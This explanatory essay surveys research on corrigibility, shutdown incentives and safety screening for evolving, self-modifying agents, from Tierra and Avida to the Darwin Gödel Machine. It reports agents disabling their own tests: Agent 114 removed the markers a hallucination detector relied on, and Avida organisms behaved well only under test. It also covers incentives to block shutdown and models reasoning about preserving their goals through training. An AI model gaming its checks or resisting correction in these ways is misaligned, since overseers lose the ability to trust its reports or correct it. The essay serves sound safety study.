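| Hedonistic | by whatever goal it will have then | 0.7 | 1 | changes its goal |
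| Ignorant | by its current goal, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.7 | 0.7 | is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | by its current goal, foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.7 | 0 | keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of each row. Their model exaggerates the agents' powers by letting them change themselves in any way at any moment, and it assumes that the agents know which actions change them. They conclude that self-modification is harmless to the original goal only for the realistic agent. If the designers got that goal wrong and tried to correct it, they expect the realistic agent to resist, but this is an inference because only the agent can change its goal in their model. Their theorem also does not rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

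The same distinction applies to the loop that runs a population, whatever its agents are like. If agents can edit the evaluator, the loop may score a new version with a test that version wrote, which is the hedonistic agent's mistake. Preventing agents from editing the evaluator avoids this mistake, and the Darwin Gödel Machine protects its rule for choosing parents in the same way. However, any error in the original test then remains until a person corrects it.

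### The shutdown problem

The standard statement of what a correctable agent should do comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
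4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button is not enough, since the agent still has a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather have an agent that never starts looking, because code that searches for ways to harm its programmers is dangerous even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

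Another simple idea is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose completing its task earns a reward of 100, there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and blocking the button reduces the agent's reward by 5. If shutting down earns nothing, the expected reward is 80 for leaving the button alone and 95 for blocking it, so the agent blocks it. If shutting down earns 150, the expected reward for leaving the button alone rises to 110, but the agent could get nearly 150 by alarming its operators into pressing it. A shutdown reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only while the task's reward is exactly 100.

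Utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010) introduced in a paper of that name, adds a correction to the score an agent receives when someone shuts it down, and keeps that correction up to date. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the correction is the value the agent expected if nobody pressed the shutdown button, minus the shutdown score it expected if somebody did. On average, each action is then worth the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any value to change the odds of a press.

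This fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose making the machines obey shutdown commands takes slightly more work, and machines that keep running after a shutdown command do serious damage.

| Software for the machines | Value if nobody presses the button | Shutdown score if somebody does | Correction | Corrected value after shutdown |
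|---|---|---|---|---|
| obeys shutdown commands | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| ignores shutdown commands | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage, so the agent chooses the disobedient machines to save one point of effort. It would do the same if the damage were a million points and the saving a hundredth of a point. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not accept any loss, however small, to preserve shutdown behavior in the things it builds.

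Removing the correction doesn't help. Without it, at a 20% chance of shutdown, obedient machines are worth 0.8 × 99 = 79.2 and disobedient ones −120, so the agent has a strong reason to build obedient machines. But it has a stronger reason to block the button, which loses 5 points, and build disobedient machines, for a total of 95. The correction makes the agent indifferent to the button, and therefore also to whether its successors have one.

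An indifferent agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, so the agent values its situation at 10.

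Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all five requirements, and they doubted that the last two, preserving shutdown behavior in successors and otherwise pursuing the normal goal, were compatible. An agent that puts preserving shutdown behavior above everything else might use all its resources checking and rechecking its successors, while one that simply pursues its normal goal won't check them at all. Someone therefore has to decide how much of its resources an agent should use for checking.

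In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructed a safety layer for agents of any capability and proved that it works in a large class of simulated worlds. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, which is close to what is needed for them to pass it on to their successors. The proof covers only worlds that contain no force strong enough to break the layer. Selection for higher scores in a population of agents might become such a force if the layer lowered scores.

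*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block updates without losing any reward by doing so. It then pursues that prediction without planning further ahead, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method worked in simple grid simulations and on language models given it in their prompt. It also discourages deliberate self-modification, which is useful in an ordinary assistant but a problem in an agent whose job is to rewrite itself.

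### Learning from interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error may come to avoid interruption even if nobody has given them a reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If an interrupted trip earns nothing, going out earns 0.5 on average (ignoring travel time), so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

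Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, another, isn't. Q-learning values a step by the best action available afterwards, so the robot values going outside at 1 and goes. Sarsa values a step by the action that actually follows, including forced shutdowns, so the robot values going outside at 0.5 and stays indoors. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen instead of the one forced on it. For an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, they proved a weaker version of the property.

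The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a correct reward function, a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, and an agent that never stops exploring. Some interruptions must also fail to take effect, though fewer and fewer over time, because an agent that people always stopped at a warehouse door would never learn what was outside. The proofs describe only what the agent learns given unlimited time, and they don't cover agents that build other agents.

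Orseau and Armstrong left open whether safe interruptibility extends to policy search, which compares whole strategies by their results, much as selection does in an evolving population. If a population contained robots that stay indoors and score 0.6, and robots that go out and score 0.5, selection would favor those that stay indoors and avoid interruption, even if no robot had learned to avoid it.

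Orseau and Armstrong warn that an evaluator who ignores interrupted runs is likely to introduce another bias. For example, an agent that solves 50 tasks out of 100 could get itself interrupted on 25 of the 50 it would otherwise fail. Its score would then rise from 50% to 67% (50 out of 75), for much the same reason that the arm in the coin example seemed worth building.

### Ordered objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements by giving the agent five objectives ranked by priority. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights chosen so that better task performance can't make up for a safety violation. The weights below are invented but satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest irreversible effect that matters measures at least 0.5.

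| Objective | What the agent has to do | Range of scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | wait for a human's approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 20 |
| Switch access | leave the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 12 |
| Truthfulness | say only true things | −1 to 1 | 11 |
| Low impact | leave a range of other goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | 10 |
| Task | do the job | −1 to 1 | 1 |

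An agent that waits instead of acting gains 40 points for deference. Acting at once could gain at most 22 points for truthfulness, 10 for impact and 2 for the task, a total of 34. Acting can't score higher on the switch, because waiting already leaves it working. An agent that maximizes the sum therefore always waits, so Nayebi's design in effect requires approval before every action. A coding agent that runs hundreds of commands per task would have to wait for approval hundreds of times.

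The weights protect only against harms that the scores measure. An irreversible effect that measures 0.5 lowers the agent's total by five points, more than the two it could gain on its task. An effect that measures 0.1 lowers the total by only one point, which a gain on the task may outweigh. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how small an effect they care about. They also have to make the scores computable, and Nayebi accepts that this leaves a risk of objective hacking that depends on the quality of those measurements.

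Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the probability that an agent with imperfectly learned objectives acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times its error. This error is the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. With these weights the constant is 0.6, so an error of 0.05 allows at most a 3% chance of failure. To keep the error that low, the learned utility could be off by only about 0.01, on a scale where perfect behavior earns 32. It would have to be that accurate in every possible situation, because the bound uses the largest error rather than the average.

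A further theorem covers many rounds, in which the agent can also create other agents. This result matters most for lineages, but it is much weaker than it sounds because it assumes inheritance instead of proving it. Nayebi defines agent creation so that each new agent receives the same five objectives, and agents have no way to edit them. The theorem therefore leaves out a large part of the problem in a self-modifying population, which is whether agents could edit their objectives.

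The theorem also applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Each safety margin, the amount by which an objective outweighs what could compete with it, must exceed a bound on what all later rounds could be worth. Nayebi's conditions on the weights keep the smallest margin below a fifth of the weights' sum, so the discount factor (the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward now) must be below 1/11. Discount factors in reinforcement learning are often around 0.99.

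Even for such short-sighted agents, the bound loosens quickly as the number of rounds grows. A violation in a late round barely reduces the discounted total, so an agent can commit one and still come very close to the best total. At a discount factor of 0.05, the formula multiplies the error by about 168,000 over five rounds and by about 540 billion over ten.

Two other guarantees in the same theorem have similar problems. The first is an upper limit on the probability that humans gradually lose control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but that limit is never below 61%. The second is that the agent will benefit people overall if the error is small enough, but this applies only if every safe situation yields the highest possible task score, and then the permitted error is zero. Nayebi's design is still a reasonable way to rank objectives in a single decision, but the theorem gives no usable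 guarantee about a lineage.

### What a checker can and cannot decide

Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker has rewritten, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. An attacker could make an agent only run a given computer program and cause a catastrophe if it finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

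Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes the point to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, which rules out a universal checker for corrigibility.

The theorem still allows checkers that handle only some programs. A checker can return "don't know", and the operators can reject every change that gets this result. The Gödel machine likewise rejects rewrites of itself that it can't verify, so it loses some good ones. A checker can also examine the text of a change. For example, a simple program can always determine whether an edit touches the file that sets an agent's permissions.

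Operators can also limit what agents may change. If agents can vary only ten on-off settings, there are 1,024 possible versions, and a computer could run the same finite set of tests on each. Operators can instead rely on a barrier such as a sandbox, which doesn't depend on predicting what a program will try.

Each of these methods has a drawback. A population with ten switches won't invent much. A check on permissions can't detect whether a new sentence in an agent's prompt makes it less willing to accept correction, because that depends on how a language model responds to the sentence. So operators can reliably protect controls such as permissions, the off switch and the evaluator, but they still have to test whether the agents are disposed to accept correction.

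Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict which agents they build, and proposes checking agents over a limited number of steps instead. According to Nayebi, randomized tests can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of violating corrigibility within that limit. This claim seems too strong as stated. An agent that violates corrigibility only when it encounters one particular 50-digit number has a probability of violation above zero, but random tests would almost never produce that number. Tests can, however, put an upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests, its operators can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases.

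### A trait that must also survive competition

Even if theorists solved the inheritance problem, so that every corrigible agent built only corrigible successors, the trait could still disappear from a population. In the construction example, obedient software lowered the score by one point out of 100. If a population draws its parents in proportion to their scores, any agents without the trait will grow in number by about 1% per generation relative to those with it, as the agents that didn't ask before deleting files did. The theorems about incentives don't address this, because they describe what an agent would choose, not how an evaluator's scores determine which agents become parents.

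Some copies will also lose the trait by accident. Suppose 1% of a corrigible agent's children lose it, their descendants never regain it, and an approval gate rejects only the offspring of incorrigible agents. If the gate rejects less than about 2% of those offspring, corrigible agents still die out. If it rejects about 21%, incorrigible agents leave 20% fewer offspring than corrigible ones and eventually settle at 5% of the population, which is the 1% loss divided by the 20% disadvantage. If only 0.1% of children lost the trait, the same gate would hold that share at 0.5%. Reliable inheritance makes a mediocre gate much more effective, but the gate is still needed as long as corrigibility lowers scores.

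These figures are based on the assumption that an incorrigible agent behaves no better when a gate is judging it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent might behave better, since it cares about what its future versions will do. Recent models sometimes reason in a similar way. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), by Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, describes examples they noticed in transcripts of standard tests. The model occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models, reasoning for instance that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments didn't mention training. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to exclude certain outputs from training.

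In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, so the examples are not evidence that it resists correction. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during training. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well until training ended. In a population, an agent that reasoned this way could behave well whenever it thought its answers would decide whether it became a parent.

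## Experiments with digital organisms and selective breeding

Selection can produce programs that behave well only while being tested, even if the programs can't reason about testing. The evidence comes from digital evolution, in which researchers let small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and see which copies spread. These programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they reproduce so quickly that researchers can follow thousands of generations and rerun an experiment that surprises them. More encouragingly, animal breeding shows that people can steer evolution towards traits they want, at least when they decide which animals reproduce.

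### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its copies soon filled the memory, and the simulator made room by deleting programs, usually the oldest or those that made the most errors. The simulator also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. Nothing evaluated or scored the programs, and a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

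Each program in Tierra finds its own parts by searching for short markers in the code. In the original program, flipping one particular bit turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long, so it leaves the copying routine out of its child. The child can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, so the child uses a neighbor's copying routine. This parasite outcompetes its host because it has much less to copy. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could execute in under an hour.

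Some programs then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Next came hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and changed the parasite's record of what to copy, so the parasite copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors were closely related, and some evolved to reproduce only in groups. Cheats later invaded these groups.

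Ray didn't design any of these strategies, but he wrote the rule that let programs run each other's code, and he expected the simulated operating system to determine whether relationships such as parasitism were possible. A careful designer could therefore have predicted some kind of exploitation, but not which kind. Tierra's simulator also stopped programs from overwriting each other's memory, and no mutation could remove that rule. Hyper-parasites took over parasites without breaking it, because it didn't cover processor settings. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code could change the settings of the parasite's own processor.

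### A population that adapted to its screening test

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own protected memory and rewards it with faster execution for performing logical tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop a population from replicating faster. Ofria was studying how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, and faster replication would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

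Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. They therefore seemed not to replicate during the test, and the system let them through.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

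Those odds are good enough for the trait to spread because the system tested only new mutants, not exact copies of organisms that had passed. If the trait lets an organism leave 1.5 times as many offspring, half of the mutants fail the test, but the descendants of the rest make up the loss in two generations, since 0.5 × 1.5² is 1.125. Stricter testing would change which organisms pass. With ten tests per mutant, an organism that performed the tasks half the time would pass about once in a thousand attempts, but one that did so a tenth of the time would still pass 35% of the time.

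Ofria finally solved the problem by moving the check into the main environment. The system tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The first set of organisms behaved well only under test, like the hypothetical agents that could slip past an approval gate. They arose by random mutation and had no goal of deceiving anyone. This is one researcher's anecdote, without figures for how many runs Ofria made or how long the evasion took to evolve. Lehman and colleagues chose it for a collection of surprises, so it provides little evidence of how often populations defeat their screens.

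Ofria's setup also made evasion more likely than it would be elsewhere. His test penalized the fast replication that the main environment rewarded, so any organism that got past it had a large advantage. Agents would be under much less selection pressure to evade a screen for a fault that doesn't raise their scores. Ofria's repair worked because he could measure replication speed directly in the main environment, but an overseer who wants to remove agents that resist correction has no comparable measure.

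Evolved programs can also damage the evaluator. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates in one experiment by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave the whole population perfect scores, which hid the programs' faults. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg eventually produced real repairs after its users changed the scoring or prohibited certain behavior.

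### Replaying evolution

Researchers can rerun evolution to find out whether an unwelcome result like Ofria's was likely or a fluke. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 laboratory studies relevant to this question, most of them with microbes. The studies used three designs, and an experiment that began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* includes an example of each.

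| Design | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | kept all 12 populations in identical conditions for more than 65,000 generations | all became much fitter, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen |
| Analytic replay | restarted that population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history | the ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later |
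| Historical difference | took bacteria from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and fed them maltose for 1,000 more | their fitness on maltose differed widely at first but quickly converged |

The citrate had been in the growth medium from the start, but only one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to use it, after more than 31,000 generations. That population then grew several times larger. If the researchers had kept only five populations, chosen at random, they would have had a 58% chance of missing this. The replays showed that earlier mutations had made the ability possible long before it appeared. A reviewer of a self-modifying population could face the same difficulty, since a change that looks harmless when it is approved may make a much larger one possible later.

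In another analytic replay, researchers studied a lineage that had beaten a fitter rival. The lineage won because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. This is another reason to keep low-scoring agents in an archive and to monitor more than the top scorers.

Evolution looks more or less repeatable depending on what researchers measure. Blount and colleagues found that populations in the same conditions usually reach similar fitness, but often differ more in other traits and in their genes. The populations also tend to differ in how well they do in conditions they did not evolve in. This is a problem for the safety of evolving AI agents, because the conditions they evolve in are the evaluator's tasks. Repeated runs might reach similar scores on those tasks and still differ in everything the tasks don't measure.

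Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, evolved several copies of each population of digital organisms and moved them to new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one. They soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment no longer rewarded. Populations that had developed few computational abilities in their first environment couldn't acquire them in the second.

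If agents evolve in the same way, a safe habit will last only while something keeps rewarding it, and designers who plan to add safety later may find that they can't. The second prediction is less certain, because an agent that writes new code on purpose can make changes that random mutation can't.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed using replays to study safety. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. An archive of agents makes this easy to set up, since researchers can restart from stored versions as they do with frozen bacteria. The obstacle is time, since 12 full runs in sequence would take almost six months at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of about two weeks per run.

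### Language models as a source of mutations

Researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI ran replays in which a language model wrote the mutations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the first warriors and then revised them.

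In the simpler experiment, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a typical evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%, so each was largely specialized against its own opponent. Warriors that the same model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% on average.

In the main experiment, the objective changed each round because the system had to evolve a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied more of the human warriors. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but not in their code. The convergence in performance was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could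 detect it only by combining many runs.

For an overseer, this suggests that behavioral tests may carry over from one run to another better than familiarity with the code does. The code is still informative, since a simple statistical model given only numerical summaries of the warriors' code explained 46% of the variation in how many human opponents they could beat or tie. That is impressive because small changes to a warrior can completely change a battle. But the model was trained on warriors from the same experiment, so it may do much worse on the new kinds of strategies that an open-ended search is supposed to find.

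Kumar and colleagues also found that when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the runs contained many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Testing new warriors against up to ten past champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Overseers who update a safety test as their agents change would probably be wise to keep the old tests too, in case an old fault comes back.

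### Breeding foxes, hens and pictures

Core War warriors converged on whatever won battles, whereas breeders choose the trait they want a population to converge on. The best-known example is a Soviet experiment on foxes. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began by testing about 100 foxes a year and breeding a dozen that were slightly calmer than the rest. When the work moved to a larger farm in 1960, Lyudmila Trut chose the calmest 10% there.

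*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how researchers sorted the foxes into classes, the lowest for those that fled or bit. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the researchers added an "elite" class for those that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut puts the elite at 2% of that generation. Their share rose to 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the 20th, and was later about 70%. Ecoffet and colleagues, who say the change took about 30 generations, cite the experiment as evidence that people can reshape what open-ended evolution has produced.

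The foxes were an easier case than agents are likely to be. Belyaev and Trut rejected most of the animals and could select almost entirely for tameness. Developers also want agents that are good at their work. If they keep the top 20% by performance and then the safest half of those, they reject 90% of the agents, but the safety step removes only half of the agents that reach it. The foxes were also tested through contact with people, the situation in which tameness matters, while Ofria's organisms could distinguish the test from the main environment.

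The results of selective breeding also depend on whether the breeder scores individuals or groups. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a placid one but bullies its eight cage-mates into laying 10 fewer each. A breeder who compares whole cages won't choose the aggressive hen, because it reduces the cage's total by 60 eggs, but a breeder who picks the best individual layers will.

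In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) put one family of hens in each cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Because the comparison hens were unselected, the experiment doesn't show how selecting the best individuals would have turned out, but it does show that selection can quickly make animals less harmful to one another without making them less productive.

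An evaluator could score groups of agents that share memory or tools. A Tierra parasite does well among hosts, but a group made up only of parasites can't reproduce. However, a group score reveals less about any one agent.

People can also select by eye. On the website Picbreeder, visitors picked computer-generated images they liked and the site produced variations on them. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley combined this kind of selection with novelty search, an algorithm that favors results unlike earlier ones. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, human input made the search more efficient. They suggest testing whether it could also make the results safer, which Woolley and Stanley's experiment did not address.

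Having people make the choices takes a lot of time. Kumar and colleagues' simpler experiment consisted of 294 searches of 1,000 steps each, and a person who spent ten seconds on every step would have needed more than 800 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to make most of the choices. That would save time but add another evaluator that a population could adapt to.

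Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the foxes with two well-known failures. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were supposed to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Two cases don't establish how often such interventions fail. But Trut could decline to breed from an aggressive fox, while the toads and bees reproduced outside human control, as in the ecosystem scenario of Müller and colleagues.

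### What carries over to language-model agents

The Avida result probably understates how quickly agents could adapt to a test. Ofria's organisms could adapt only after a random mutation happened to make them respond to the test's inputs. A language model can recognize a test from its wording, and an agent that rewrites itself could add a special case for that test in a single evolutionary step. But developers can influence how an agent changes itself much more than Ray could influence a random bit flip. They can instruct the agent, train it and read its explanation of each change. Language models also start with habits learned from human writing and safety training, which gives developers a better starting point than breeders have with aggressive foxes.

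The experiments on slow, cumulative change apply less directly to current systems. If a trait gives its carriers 1% more offspring, they take about 70 generations to double in number relative to their rivals, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 agents in its run. In a population this small, chance and single large rewrites are likely to matter more than slight advantages. Slight advantages would matter more if runs became longer and cheaper.

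Containment carries over least well to AI agents. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Core War programs are also written in a language that runs only on a simulated machine, so a program that escaped would be meaningless text. A coding agent can't be contained this way, because its code has to run on ordinary computers to be useful.

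## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers who let coding agents rewrite themselves rely on barriers weaker than a simulated machine. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and restricted network access, and they didn't use the evolved agents on real software projects. The agents became much better at programming. In a separate run, an agent got a perfect score by disabling the test meant to evaluate it.

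### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new agent

The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model, a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a file editor that could only overwrite whole files. Every other agent in the archive descends from it.

To choose a parent, the system gives each agent a weight that depends on a, the share of its tasks it solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

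weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. The first factor in the weight is about 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and 0.5 for one that solves 50%, so the stronger agent starts with about ten times the chance. Each child lowers that chance, and after nine children the stronger agent is about as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%.

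This rule gives weak agents a smaller chance of being chosen as parents than the simplified version used earlier. In the same invented archive of four agents, the chance that the top scorer, D, becomes the next parent rises from 47% to 61%. The chance for C, the weak agent that turned out to be a stepping stone, falls from 22% to 12%.

Once the system has picked a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, then proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The o1 model also saw the private tests for the failed task, so it could have cheated by telling the parent to build in the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

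The agents were tested on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. Testing is expensive, at about $350 for 60 tasks, so each new agent started with ten. Only agents that could still edit code went on to 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two tried another 140.

Only about 41 of the 80 new agents in the SWE-bench run (51%) could still edit code. The system discarded the others.

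### Results after 80 evolutionary steps

The best agent after 80 steps solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models behind these agents date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are evidence about the method but a poor guide to what coding agents can do in late 2026.

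The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial systems. The changes behind its score were sensible and unsurprising. The agents learned to view files by line, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have another model pick the best.

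The Polyglot results also show how much a search can overstate its best agent's performance. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The gain was therefore almost a third smaller on the full set. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat inflated too.

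Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system improved by only three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents also make better changes, contributed less. When the first agent made every change, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A developer worried about agents that edit themselves could therefore have one fixed agent make all the changes and still get most of the improvement.

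The 11-point difference is also uncertain. The full run cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues describe repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those results are consistent, but they don't show how much the reduced versions' scores would vary.

The evolved agents also did better in some settings they had not evolved in. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against the first agent's 20.0%. With two Claude models in place of the original one, it gained only about one point on Polyglot. Zhang and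 colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize, but the results support this much better for the SWE-bench agent than for the Polyglot agent.

Transfer also complicates approval. Running the same code with a different model raised the score to 59.5% without further evolution. A reviewer who approved the agent with the old model would have approved a considerably less capable system than the one users could create by switching models.

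### Choosing parents by their descendants

Always picking the top scorer as the parent gave worse results than the full rule, which suggests that an agent's own score doesn't reliably show how good a parent it will be. According to Srikanth and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, addresses this by choosing parents based on the combined success of their descendants. Suppose agent F solves 20 tasks and its three children solve 18, 19 and 20, while agent G solves 16 and its children solve 22, 24 and 26. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor F, but a rule based on descendants would favor G. Overseers could use similar records to find agents whose descendants often break rules, although a new agent has no descendants to judge. The method could also make objective hacking worse. If an agent discovered a way to cheat the benchmark and passed it on, its descendants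 would score well and the system would rate that agent as an excellent parent.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

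To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. A model that imitated earlier tool calls would tend to copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had invented a call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for inventing no calls and, only if it earned that point, a second for using real tools throughout. The final score was the average across the tasks, with a maximum of 2.

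In the 150-step run, Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, without cheating. Its ancestors had improved how the code recorded tool use, and agents in the lineage then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues call the result a partial solution.

Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had no markers to find, so it reported no invented calls, even though the problem remained.

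The edit looks harmless. The agent's code comments describe it as recording tool calls in a "structured format", which a hurried reviewer could easily mistake for tidying up. It isn't clear whether the model was trying to cheat or made a poor design choice that happened to score well. Selection favors the higher score in either case, just as it favored the Avida organisms that stopped replicating under test, although those organisms, unlike the agent, had no instructions to follow.

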